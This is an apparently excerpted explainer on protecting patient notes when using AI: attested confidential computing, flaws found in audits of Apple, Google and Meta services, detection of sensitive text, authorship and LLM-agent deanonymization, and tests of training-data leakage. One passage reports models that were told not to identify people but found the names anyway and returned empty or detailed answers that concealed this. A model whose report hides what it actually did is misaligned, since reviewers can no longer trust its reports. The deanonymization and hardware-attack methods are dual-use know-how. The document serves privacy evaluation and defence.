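Memory encryption wouldn't help if the company's program inside the environment sent a copy of every note to its staff, so the hospital needs to know which program is running. When the virtual machine starts, the chip calculates a checksum of the loaded software, called a measurement. One common checksum function, SHA-256, turns "hello" into a number that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Any change to the software changes the measurement just as unpredictably, and nobody knows how to write a second program with the same measurement.

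The chip puts the measurement in an attestation report, which it signs with a key derived from a secret that AMD built into that particular chip. Anyone can check the signature against AMD's certificates.

### From the hospital to the server and back

Mrs Keller's note would travel like this:

1. The hospital's computer sends the server a new random number and asks for an attestation report.
2. The environment creates a public key for encrypting messages and a private key for decrypting them. The chip signs a report that covers the measurement, the random number and the public key.
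3. The hospital's computer checks the signature, the random number and the version of the chip's firmware, and looks up the measurement in a list of approved software. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.
4. It encrypts the note with the public key. The company's other machines can pass the note on but cannot read it.
5. The environment decrypts the note, the model summarises it, and the environment encrypts the summary for the hospital.
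6. The environment deletes the note and the summary.

In some systems, a separate key store makes the decision in step 3. It holds the private key and lets the environment use the key only if the measurement matches an approved value.

The hospital can't watch the note being deleted, so it relies on the approved software having no way to keep it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes an extra precaution in the service Apple introduced in 2024. The server generates new random encryption keys for its disk at every restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

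All this slows the model down very little. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead below 7% for most language-model queries on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. A summary that normally takes ten seconds would usually take less than 0.7 seconds longer. The overhead comes mainly from encrypting data between the processor and the GPU, and it approaches zero for larger models and longer texts. It may differ on Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, which can also encrypt the links between several GPUs.

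Sousa and Kern's review has no group for this technology. It resembles the trusted methods because it protects the note while the model runs. It is also a verification method, because the protection is worth little unless the hospital checks the server first. However, the verification methods in the review check texts and models rather than machines.

### What the hospital still has to trust

The hospital no longer has to trust the company's technicians, but it has to trust AMD and Nvidia, whose signatures are its only evidence that the protection exists. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of Google's service by the security firm NCC Group, points out that whoever designs the hardware could always build in a way to extract the data. Google designs the TPUs that run its models, so its users have to trust one company as both chip designer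 and operator.

The hospital also has to trust the code, including anything the chip didn't measure. Before Meta launched its service, the security firm Trail of Bits found two ways around the measurement, which it describes in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The service loaded some settings after the chip took the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used them to load a program that copied every message. The measurement also left out the tables that list the machine's hardware for the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have added a fake device to these tables, and the system would have given that device access to protected memory. In both cases, the attestation would still have looked valid.

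The program that checks the evidence can also have flaws. Meta's accepted whatever version number the firmware reported, so an attacker could have passed off old, vulnerable firmware as new. The reports also contained no random number from the user's phone, so an attacker who had broken into one environment once could have saved its report and keys, then used them to run a fake server that phones would accept as Meta's.

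Meta fixed all four problems. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Before the launch, Meta resolved 16 completely and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits regards the issues as mistakes in building and running the service rather than flaws in the basic idea, but expects other services to make the same mistakes.

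### Public logs and readable code

Someone also has to decide which measurements to approve. If the company controls the list, it could approve a version of the software that copies notes and run it only for this hospital. The hospital's check would still pass, because the attestation would be genuine and the measurement would be on the list.

A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list of software releases from which the company cannot secretly remove an entry. The hospital's computer accepts only software in the log, so the company would have to publish the special version's measurement before using that version, and anyone watching the log could ask what it was for. Meta uses a log run by an outside company, Cloudflare.

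But a log entry is only a checksum. If nobody outside the company can inspect the code, the attestation proves that the server is running the program whose measurement begins 2cf24dba, but doesn't show whether that program copies notes. To check that, outsiders need the program itself, and preferably its source code. They can confirm that the published source matches the running program only if there is a way to compile it that always gives the same measurement. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress on this but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

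Apple promises to publish every production version of its server software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update comes out. A server could therefore process notes for up to three months with software that no outsider has examined. The risk that researchers might later discover a backdoor should deter Apple from adding one, but if it did add one, Mrs Keller's diagnosis could leak before they found it.

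### The services compared

Apple, Google and Meta all run such services for features on phones and computers. The table also draws on Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, which announced a second version of Apple's service in June 2026, and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025).

| Service | Hardware | What the attestation covers | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, Apple's data centres | Apple's own chips | All code on the server, which the user's device compares with a public log | Every production version in compiled form, some source code, and a test version that runs on a Mac |
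| Apple Private Cloud Compute, Google Cloud | Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs, Google's Titan security chip | Software that Apple has approved, with at least two independent vendors vouching for the most sensitive components | Apple promises all programs in compiled form, research tools, and access to live servers in a research mode |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD processors, Google's TPUs | The software on each server, which Google's internal systems check | Checksums of the programs from 2025, and a tamper-proof record of server software from September 2026 |
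| Meta Private Processing | AMD processors, Nvidia H100 GPUs | The virtual machine, firmware and GPU, with measurements that the phone compares with Cloudflare's log | The log of software releases, though outsiders can't easily rebuild the software exactly |

Apple's original service gives outsiders the most to examine. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that one of the firm's researchers found using Apple's public test version. The program that sets up a server unpacked files without checking where they would end up. An attacker who controlled the server's configuration could have written files with full system rights and redirected operating data about the model to another machine. In the published source code, a function for validating part of the configuration was empty. Apple paid the researcher $150,000.

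Apple keeps control of the software in the version on Google Cloud. To guard against tampering in the supply chain, it also records all the hardware in an append-only ledger. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machine, which most services leave outside the attestation. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users may not have had all of them.

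In the version of Google's service that Anderson and colleagues reviewed, the phone encrypted requests with a public key it already knew. Google's key store held the private key and decrypted requests only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages Google's computing jobs. Borg Prime issued the token after checking the server's attestation. The phone didn't compare measurements itself, so users relied on Google to check its own servers.

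Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 working days on the review. They concluded that the system protected users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data, for example by having Borg Prime issue false tokens. They also found that someone might identify users from the timing of their requests, though they rated this as hard to exploit. The review did not cover the AMD platform. The consultants had to take Google's word for some claims. They watched over a shared screen as Google crashed its own programs to show that no copy of the memory remained.

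Google has since changed the design. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that devices will be able to verify the server software before sending personal data. The service previously deleted information after each task, but Google plans to keep it between sessions, encrypted with keys held only on the user's devices. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 on Google's first confidential TPU, which runs alongside AMD processors.

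NCC Group (2025) also reviewed Meta's service and confirmed that the service keeps no user data after processing. The review found that the service's guarantees depend mainly on the AMD and Nvidia hardware. Meta now uses the same system for Incognito Chat, a 2026 WhatsApp feature (PPC Land).

### Attacks on the hardware

The encryption key stays inside the chip, but encrypted data travels between the chip and the memory over connections that someone can tap. In the TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, researchers placed a recording device on these connections in servers with AMD and Intel processors. The chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can see when a value repeats. The researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including some that sign attestation reports. With a signing key, an attacker can produce a valid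 report for a machine that has no protection.

The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system. That excludes most criminals, but not the operator or a technician in its data centre. These are the people the hospital wanted protection from. AMD and Intel replied that their products aren't designed to withstand such physical attacks.

Side-channel attacks don't require opening the machine. In one called Prime and Probe, a program on the same processor fills part of the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, then checks which entries the protected program has displaced. This reveals which memory addresses the protected program used, and sometimes information about the data itself. According to Meta, AMD leaves defending against such attacks to the developers of the protected software. Apple says it doesn't rely on the hardware alone to stop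 them, and also holds the host software to its rules on published code and staff access.

An eavesdropper can also see the timing of messages and, as with encrypted inference, their length. Anderson and colleagues note that Google's service didn't pad requests to hide their length.

The companies try to make physical attacks expensive and hard to aim at a particular user. Meta restricts which individual processors its service trusts. For the servers in its own data centres, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacturing, then seals each server with a tamper switch and checks it again when it arrives. Apple's devices encrypt each request for only a few servers, and an outside relay hides where the request came from. An attacker who had opened one server would receive a small, random share of requests and couldn't steer a particular user's request to it. But the relay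 doesn't remove names from the text, so if Mrs Keller's note reached that server, the attacker would know whose it was.

### Protected hardware for a hospital

The three companies' services support features in their own apps and devices, so the hospital couldn't easily use them to sort thousands of notes. It also can't add this protection to an ordinary chat service, because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, customers can't turn on a TEE or verify its attestation unless the provider lets them.

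Some smaller vendors run models in hardware the user can check. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journal app that sends work to a protected server on Microsoft's cloud if the user's computer is too weak to run the model. The app's open-source code contains the approved values, so the vendor can't change them without releasing a new version to everyone. The app requests a fresh statement from the server and reads the firmware version from the chip's certificate, which avoids two of the mistakes in Meta's original design. If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

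The hospital could also rent a protected machine and run an open model on it. Google Cloud provides client and server software that checks the server and then encrypts prompts so that only that server can read them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google offers a preview of protected machines with Nvidia GPUs that are cheaper than the H100, and that DigiCert, an outside company, can verify the attestation.

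If the hospital rented a machine, it could choose the code and keep the list of approved measurements itself. Outside the hospital, it would mainly have to trust the chip makers and the data centre's physical security. It would also have to revise the list after every security update, because each update changes the measurement, and the hospital's computers would not send any notes until someone had checked and approved the new version.

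## Checking text for secrets and traceable authors

Encryption and protected hardware can hide a note from the company that runs the model, but the hospital still has to decide which notes it may release. It can automatically check whether a text contains something sensitive and whether someone could trace the text to a person. In their review, Sousa and Kern class both checks as verification methods.

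### Why keyword lists fail

The simplest detector looks for words on a list, such as "hepatitis" and "HIV". It would flag Mrs Keller's note, but also a circular offering staff free hepatitis vaccinations. It would miss "She has started tenofovir, and her husband should be vaccinated", from which a doctor would probably guess hepatitis B.

More elaborate detectors learn which words tend to occur near the listed ones, and might well learn "tenofovir", but they give a word the same score wherever it occurs. *Sensitive Information Detection* (Neerbek, 2020) describes an Enron email about a prepay transaction, a type of deal that experts had labelled in the company's emails. The email discusses letters of credit and collateral but never uses the word "prepay", and keyword models flagged none of its words.

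Neerbek and two colleagues had published an alternative in 2018 that uses the structure of the sentence. A parser divides the sentence into nested phrases, and a neural network works upwards from the words, combining two neighbouring vectors at a time:

phrase = σ(W₁ × left part + W₂ × right part + b)

W₁, W₂ and b are learned weights, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. In the sentence "We may have to move to cash margining if necessary", the network combines "cash" and "margining" before adding the vague words around them. It ends up with one vector for the whole sentence and uses it to predict whether the sentence is sensitive.

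Training requires labels only for whole documents, and each sentence inherits its document's label. If a sentence occurs in three documents and one of them is sensitive, the network learns a probability of one third that the sentence is sensitive. A sentence that occurs only in sensitive documents gets a probability close to 1.

Neerbek reports better results than with keyword methods. Still, with the largest word vectors tried, the network labelled 76% of the validation sentences correctly, compared with 68% for always answering "not sensitive". Some of the errors may come from the labels, since harmless sentences in sensitive emails are labelled sensitive.

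### Scoring sensitivity

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a holiday plan from a cancer diagnosis if both count as private. In *Towards Content Sensitivity Analysis*, Battaglia, Bioglio and Pensa (2020) proposed scoring content from −1 (least sensitive) to 1 (most sensitive). A score of 0 means the sensitivity is unknown, for instance because a reader would need the rest of the conversation to judge it.

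One definition counts content as sensitive if most users would feel uncomfortable writing or reading it because it may reveal someone's private life to the wrong people. For example, a doctor may reveal something private by writing about patients with cancer, but not by writing about the disease itself. A more detailed version scores each part of a text separately for each person it mentions. If Mr Keller's note says that his wife has hepatitis B, that sentence should score much higher for her than for him.

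Battaglia and colleagues tested only a simpler yes-or-no version. They had 14 people label 829 social media posts, and for 150 of the posts the most common answer was "unable to decide". They trained classifiers on 611 of the others. The best one found only 25.8% of the sensitive posts, which they blame partly on the small number of examples. Bioglio and Pensa (2022), in *Analysis and classification of privacy-sensitive content in social media posts*, got better results from deep networks with about 10,000 labelled posts, and found that methods based on word lists did not work in realistic conditions.

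Researchers now also use language models to score how privacy-sensitive a text is. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) compares models' 1-to-5 ratings of 250 texts with people's views. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) describes using a large model's ratings to train a smaller one. A hospital could run the smaller model on its own machines.

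### What people reveal about themselves

Mrs Keller may also reveal her illness herself, in a post on a patients' forum. *A Semantics-based Approach to Disclosure Classification in User-Generated Online Content* (Akiti, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2020) detects such self-disclosure with semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom. In "I caught hepatitis B in Graz", it labels "caught" as the verb, "I" as the person, "hepatitis B" as the thing caught and "Graz" as the place. The method detects disclosures of both feelings and facts such as age or address. On Reddit posts, it did better than standard classifiers, including one based on BERT.

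Chatbot conversations make it harder to tell whose secret a text contains. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) prompts a language model to extract only what users reveal about themselves, because many conversations involve fictional characters. If Mrs Keller, who has hepatitis, asks for a short story about a judge with the same disease, the detector should ignore the judge's diagnosis.

Finding a disclosure doesn't show how far it narrows the search for the author. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for k-anonymity Estimation* (2025) describes a system in which a language model picks out the disclosures that public statistics cover and estimates how many people fit them, much as the hospital counted the judges in Graz. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), 44 Reddit users looked at designs for displaying such estimates and expected to need more context and support before they could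 act on the numbers.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the hospital wants to find every note that, like Mr Keller's, reveals the illness of someone other than the patient. Such notes make up 1% of its 10,000. Its detector finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other notes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals someone else's illness | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Does not | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
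| All notes | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags (16%) are correct. The detector is still useful if someone reads the flagged notes, because 590 notes are far fewer than 10,000. But if the hospital automatically deletes every flagged note, it loses 495 harmless ones. Either way, it releases five notes that it meant to hold back.

If the detector found all 100 notes, the share of correct flags would rise only slightly, to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to 66%.

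*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to search posts by AI agents for private details about their owners. Two of the researchers checked samples of the model's decisions. They found that 12.0% of its high-confidence flags and 41.1% of its medium-confidence flags were wrong, and that it had missed a disclosure in 1.7% of the posts it cleared.

The paper calls the first two figures false positive rates, but they are shares of the flags, so they aren't comparable with the 5% in the hospital example. Applied to all the posts, the figures imply that the detector found roughly 93% of the disclosures and wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless posts. That is slightly worse than the invented detector in the hospital example. Yet about 78% of its flags were right, because nearly one post in five revealed something. With the same error rates on the hospital's notes, only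 about 13% of its flags would be right.

### Recognising an author by style

If Mrs Keller posts on the forum under a false name, her style may still give her away. Traditional methods of authorship attribution count words that people use without thinking, such as "the" and "but", and typical sequences of parts of speech.

Sousa and Kern describe a neural version for short texts, published by Shrestha and colleagues in 2017. It works with overlapping sequences of characters, such as "jud", "udg" and "dge" in "judge". The network keeps only the strongest match in the text for each pattern it has learned, then uses these matches to choose an author.

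The subject of a text can mislead such a system. The forum post and Mrs Keller's court judgments would have few words in common, so an attacker's system would have to ignore topic and genre and compare only style. Barlas and Stamatatos worked on this problem in 2020. The discharge note would not help this attacker, because it is in the style of the doctor who wrote it.

Programmers also have recognisable habits. In 2018 and 2019, Abuhamad and colleagues built systems that weight each term in a source file by how often it appears there and how rare it is in other files, then train a neural network to recognise programmers from these weights. Sousa and Kern explain that this could help investigators find out who wrote a piece of malware, but could also unmask anonymous contributors to open-source projects.

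Scientific papers are a convenient test because many conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers aren't told each other's names. Caragea, Uban and Dinu (2019), in *The Myth of Double-Blind Review Revisited*, trained a network on papers from two computational linguistics conferences. The table shows its results for the 100 most prolific authors at one of them, ACL.

| What the network used | Papers with a true author among its ten best guesses |
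|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 18.1% |
| Style | 26.7% |
| Words of the whole text | 48.3% |
| Reference list | 86.7% |
| Everything | 87.9% |
| Random guessing | about 10% |

The 87% in the study's abstract is how often the network's ten guesses for a paper included at least one of its authors. Writing style contributed little. The reference list was so revealing partly because researchers cite themselves. For 55% of these papers, the ten people cited most often included at least one of the authors.

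In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) also used a paper's text and the names in its bibliography to identify who wrote it. They attributed up to 73% of papers correctly in collections with up to 2,000 authors.

In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a language model only a paper's title and abstract, plus five candidate authors. The model picked the right author 42% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 researchers. The researchers are a poor benchmark because they did worse than random guessing, which would score 20%.

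The model's result depends heavily on the other four candidates. When they came from a database that matched research topics more closely, the model's shortlists averaged 2.78 names and included the true author 51% of the time, compared with 56% expected for random shortlists of that size. The model was probably recognising research topics, which no longer helped when all five candidates worked on the same one.

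ACL reviewers may be able to find out who wrote a paper without analysing its text. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher) reports that since February 2024 ACL has let authors post their papers publicly under their own names during review.

### Tracing people by what they write about

The personal details and interests in a person's writing can be more revealing than their style. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to a language-model agent with web search.

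The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 and named the wrong person for 25. It gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from published interviews about their use of AI, though Lermen and colleagues had to judge these matches by hand.

They also tested the reverse attack, which starts with a person's name and looks for their pseudonymous account. A language model summarised each profile, an embedding search produced 100 candidates, and other models chose among them and estimated their confidence. At a confidence threshold where 99% of its answers were right, the attack found 45.1% of 987 people among about 89,000 accounts. An older method based on fixed attributes such as city, employer and programming language found 0.1%.

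People become easier to identify as they write more, so a new post may expose someone whose earlier posts did not. An attack that linked Reddit users across two sets of posts by the films they discussed identified 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Attackers have the same problem with rare cases as the hospital's detector. Many of the people they look for have no account in the collection, and any match for such a person is false. Lermen and colleagues express this as

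precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Precision is the share of the attack's matches that are correct, and π is the share of people sought who have an account there. TPR is the share of these account holders whom the attack matches to the right account, and FMR is the share it matches to a wrong one. FPIR is the share of people without an account whom the attack still matches to one.

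They estimate that a version of the attack would still find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find. In a million searches, that means 9 correct matches and one false match. But the test included just 5,000 people without a match, too few to show whether the attack is that precise. The estimate is possible only if the attack gave no false match for any of them. If the true false-match rate were one in 5,000, a million searches would produce about 200 false matches along with the 9 correct ones.

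Lermen and colleagues also warn that their subjects were easier to find than most people. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page has probably made little effort to stay anonymous.

### Interviews without names

When a test uses real anonymous text, nobody can confirm whether an identification is correct. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, avoided this problem by generating 822 interviews about real people whose identities they knew. These people had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives and work. A language model wrote each interview using facts from web pages the person had linked to, and Wen and Li removed names and other direct identifiers.

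They tried 15 combinations of model, reasoning effort and, for some models, access to web search. The five strongest each identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the people, and two of them used models that anyone can download. For six combinations, 89% to 97% of the answers marked as high-confidence were right, so an attacker could discard most of the wrong guesses without checking them.

To test defences, Wen and Li selected 143 interviews that at least one of 12 attack configurations had identified. After they masked names, places and similar details with Presidio, 85.3% of the interviews were still identified by at least one configuration. Kimi K3, a downloadable model, reached that figure on its own.

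| Treatment of the interview | Average success of the 12 attackers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Removing passages chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying facts with false ones | 34.2% |

Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. Most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a time period. False facts worked much better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

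These rates don't apply to an average patient, because everyone in the test had published a lot about themselves. When Wen and Li ran their attack on 1,250 real interviews, they could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. That figure is probably too low, since they used a small model and had no list of correct answers. Mrs Keller's risk depends on how much information about judges in Graz is online.

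### What a pass covers

If the hospital attacks its own redacted text in this way and the attacker finds nobody, that result holds only for the attacker it used. On the same 143 masked interviews, GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) used web search and identified 27% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 79% at its highest reasoning setting. Someone who had tested the text only with the older model would have thought it far safer than it was.

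The result also holds only for the information available on the day of the test. If the court later publishes an article welcoming Mrs Keller back from sick leave, a search that failed during the test may succeed. Blocking web search during the test would hide part of the risk, because three of the models identified 15% to 28% of the 822 people from memory alone.

The hospital also has to check more than the attacker's final answer. When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, average success fell to 21.6%, lower than with any change to the text. But among the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it in 37%, and its answer still described the person in detail in 58%, sometimes including job, employer and field of research.

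Gemini 3.1 Pro returned no names under this instruction, although the correct name appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. One model ran eight searches, including two that contained the person's real name, and then returned an empty list of candidates. The hospital would have recorded a pass if it had read only that list.

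## Measuring what a trained model gives away

Before the hospital lets staff use its fine-tuned summariser, it should find out how much the model could reveal about the notes it trained on. The test that takes the least work is to plant invented secrets in the training text and measure whether the model has learned them. Membership inference tests whether someone could tell that a particular note was in the training data. The versions that need little compute are weak, and the strongest require training over a hundred extra models. Extraction means trying to get the text itself out of the model, which can take hundreds of thousands of queries for a single passage.

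### Planted secrets

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a small network on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the network completed the number. The network had about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole training text, and they had stopped training before it began to overfit.

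They call a planted secret a canary. In another run, the canary was "The random number is 281265017". They put each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers into this sentence and ranked the results by how probable the trained model rated them. The planted number came first, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

Exposure turns the rank into a score:

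exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

For a nine-digit number, the first term is 29.9, so the score depends on the rank like this:

| Rank among a billion numbers | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

A number that the model never trained on is equally likely to get any rank, so its median exposure is 1 and its average is about 1.4. Its chance of ranking in the first thousand is one in a million. Scoring a billion sentences is slow, so testers usually score a random sample and count how many rank above the canary. If none do, they fit a curve to the scores and extrapolate.

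The hospital could plant some codes in one note each, others in five and others in twelve, because a patient like Mrs Keller may have a dozen notes. It would then train the model as planned and measure how exposure rises with repetition. Carlini and colleagues did this with Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which trains on billions of word sequences. Canaries that occurred very rarely had negligible exposure, and even one planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs memorised canaries much more readily. A canary planted once was about 1,000 times more probable than chance, and the model completely memorised one planted four times. A few thousand discharge notes are closer in size to the translation dataset.

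Common ways of preventing overfitting, such as stopping training early, did not solve the problem. Only differentially private training eliminated it, with some loss of quality.

The maximum exposure depends on how many alternatives there are. If the secret is one of 1,000 diagnoses, exposure cannot exceed 10 bits, even if the model has learned Mrs Keller's diagnosis perfectly. A secret can have high exposure and still not appear in an ordinary answer. In the experiment with the random number, the most probable first digit was 0, although the planted number began with 2.

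For the same reason, exposure can reveal memorisation that does not show in a model's ordinary answers. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) plants codes in the fine-tuning data and compares the probability of the true code with that of other codes. This detects slight increases even when the generated text shows no sign of memorisation. It also compares the model with one fine-tuned without the codes, to check that planting them has not harmed performance. According to *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the measure to models that predict people's movements, exposure has influenced audits of commercial systems and the adoption of privacy software such as TensorFlow Privacy.

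### Was this note in the training data?

Membership inference can reveal sensitive information even though the attacker must already have the text. Suppose the hospital had fine-tuned the model only on notes and letters about hepatitis patients. Someone with a routine letter about Mrs Keller that doesn't mention her illness could learn her diagnosis by showing that the letter was in the training data.

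The simplest attack measures how well the model predicts a text and classifies well-predicted texts as training data. Boilerplate is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it, so the Zlib attack also accounts for how much ordinary file compression shrinks the text. LiRA, a much stronger attack, trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and tests which group the target model resembles.

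Average accuracy is a poor measure of such attacks. Suppose the hospital tries two attacks on 1,000 notes from the training data and 1,000 that it held back from training.

| Attack | Training notes flagged | Held-back notes flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| B | 50 | 0 | 52.5% |

Attack A is more accurate, but 40% of the patients it flags were not in the training data, so a flag is weak evidence about any one patient. Attack B misses nearly every patient in the data, but all those it flags were in it. Researchers therefore report the share of training texts an attack finds (the true positive rate) at a low false positive rate, such as 1%. Many also give the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random training text above a random other text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

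Some published attacks succeeded for reasons that had little to do with the models. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular test that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from 2023 onwards as texts outside the training data. A classifier that only counted words, and had no access to any language model, identified 94.7% of the older articles at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best real attack. The classifier had learned to date the articles, and the attacks had probably benefited from the same clues.

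To avoid this, Wang and colleagues used a copy of a model saved partway through training. The text it had already processed and the text it had not yet reached came from the same shuffled dataset, so they differed only in whether the model had trained on them. On models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published attacks did significantly better than guessing.

Those attacks took fairly little compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to test how well LiRA could do, using 128 reference models for each attack. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed just under 0.7 with ordinary training.

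*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. It matched training texts with texts outside the training data for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. A word-counting classifier could no longer tell the two sets apart. Zlib, one of the simplest attacks, did as well as any other. Deliberately mismatching the texts changed some attacks' AUC by as much as 0.42, more than most attacks' advantage over guessing.

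| Test | Models attacked | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | 0.51 |
| Hayes and colleagues, one pass through the data | 10 million to 1 billion | 0.70 |
| Hayes and colleagues, ten passes | 140 million | 0.80 |
| Shi and colleagues, average over nine kinds of text | 1 to 32 billion | 0.68 |

The last figure may still be a little high. Shi and colleagues discarded any comparison text that shared too many phrases with the training data, and Wang and colleagues argue that filtering only the comparison text makes it differ from the training data. Results also varied widely around the average, and curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than web pages.

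These results should not reassure the hospital much, because they mostly concern models trained on huge collections in a single pass. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes through a small collection, and Hayes and colleagues found that repetition helps the attacker. When they trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the attack's AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Texts used late in training were also easier to detect, and the hospital's notes would be used last.

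Whether a text counts as part of the training data can be unclear. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with it, while a paraphrase of a training text can preserve the sensitive information without matching the wording. If a doctor copied a paragraph about Mrs Keller from one note into another and the hospital trained a model on only the first, an attack that flags the second note is formally wrong, but it has still detected a paragraph that was in the training data.

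### An audit for one person

Someone might want to know whether a company trained a chatbot on their forum posts. Song and Shmatikov proposed an audit for this in 2019. The auditor queries the model with many texts by one user and combines the results to judge whether the model was trained on that user's texts. To learn how models respond to text from users they were trained on, Song and Shmatikov trained ten reference models, which Hayes and colleagues describe as the first use of such models for this purpose. Song and Shmatikov's models were small networks of an older type, so the audit's success rates are weak evidence of how well it would work on current systems.

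Combining texts helps because weak signals add up. Suppose training on a user's posts raises each post's score by a fifth of a standard deviation. Using one post from each user, an auditor would rank a user whose posts were in the training data above one whose posts were not 56% of the time. Averaging the scores of 100 posts per user would raise this to 92%. The gain would be smaller in practice because one person's posts tend to resemble each other.

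Even a high score would not prove much by itself. Mrs Keller would have to show that a model not trained on her posts would rarely produce it, and she can't make the company retrain its model without them. She could compare her posts' scores with those of other people's posts, but if hers are about court procedure and theirs are about football, the scores may differ only because the model predicts legal language better.

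She could have solved this problem by planting a secret, such as a random nine-digit number, in her posts. If the model later ranked that number among the first thousand of the billion possibilities, the chance of coincidence would be one in a million. The other numbers serve as the comparison because she could equally have chosen any of them. But she would have had to plan this in advance, and she would need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. A poor rank would prove nothing, since a number that occurs once among billions of sentences may leave no measurable trace.

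A good result would show that the posts, or copies of them, were in the training data, but not who put them there or whether this was lawful. To audit the model for its patients, the hospital would have to group the notes by the person they describe instead of by author.

### Getting the text out

Extraction is the most convincing test to a layperson because it produces the training text itself. In the usual version, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), the tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success if the model continues with exactly the other 50.

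Other definitions give very different numbers. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests models that fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. With randomly placed gaps, one model recovered 56% of the missing tokens but only 0.37% of the passages word for word. The model could guess most of the easy tokens from the words around the gaps.

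Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a count of extracted passages is meaningless until the tester has run the same procedure on text the model can't have memorised. They tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked its continuation.

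| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | Expected rate for other passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent 10-token extractions could be ordinary prediction. For example, a hospital's model that completes "the patient was admitted" with "in good general condition" has probably learned only how doctors write. The longer test finds far fewer passages, but almost all of them are evidence of memorization.

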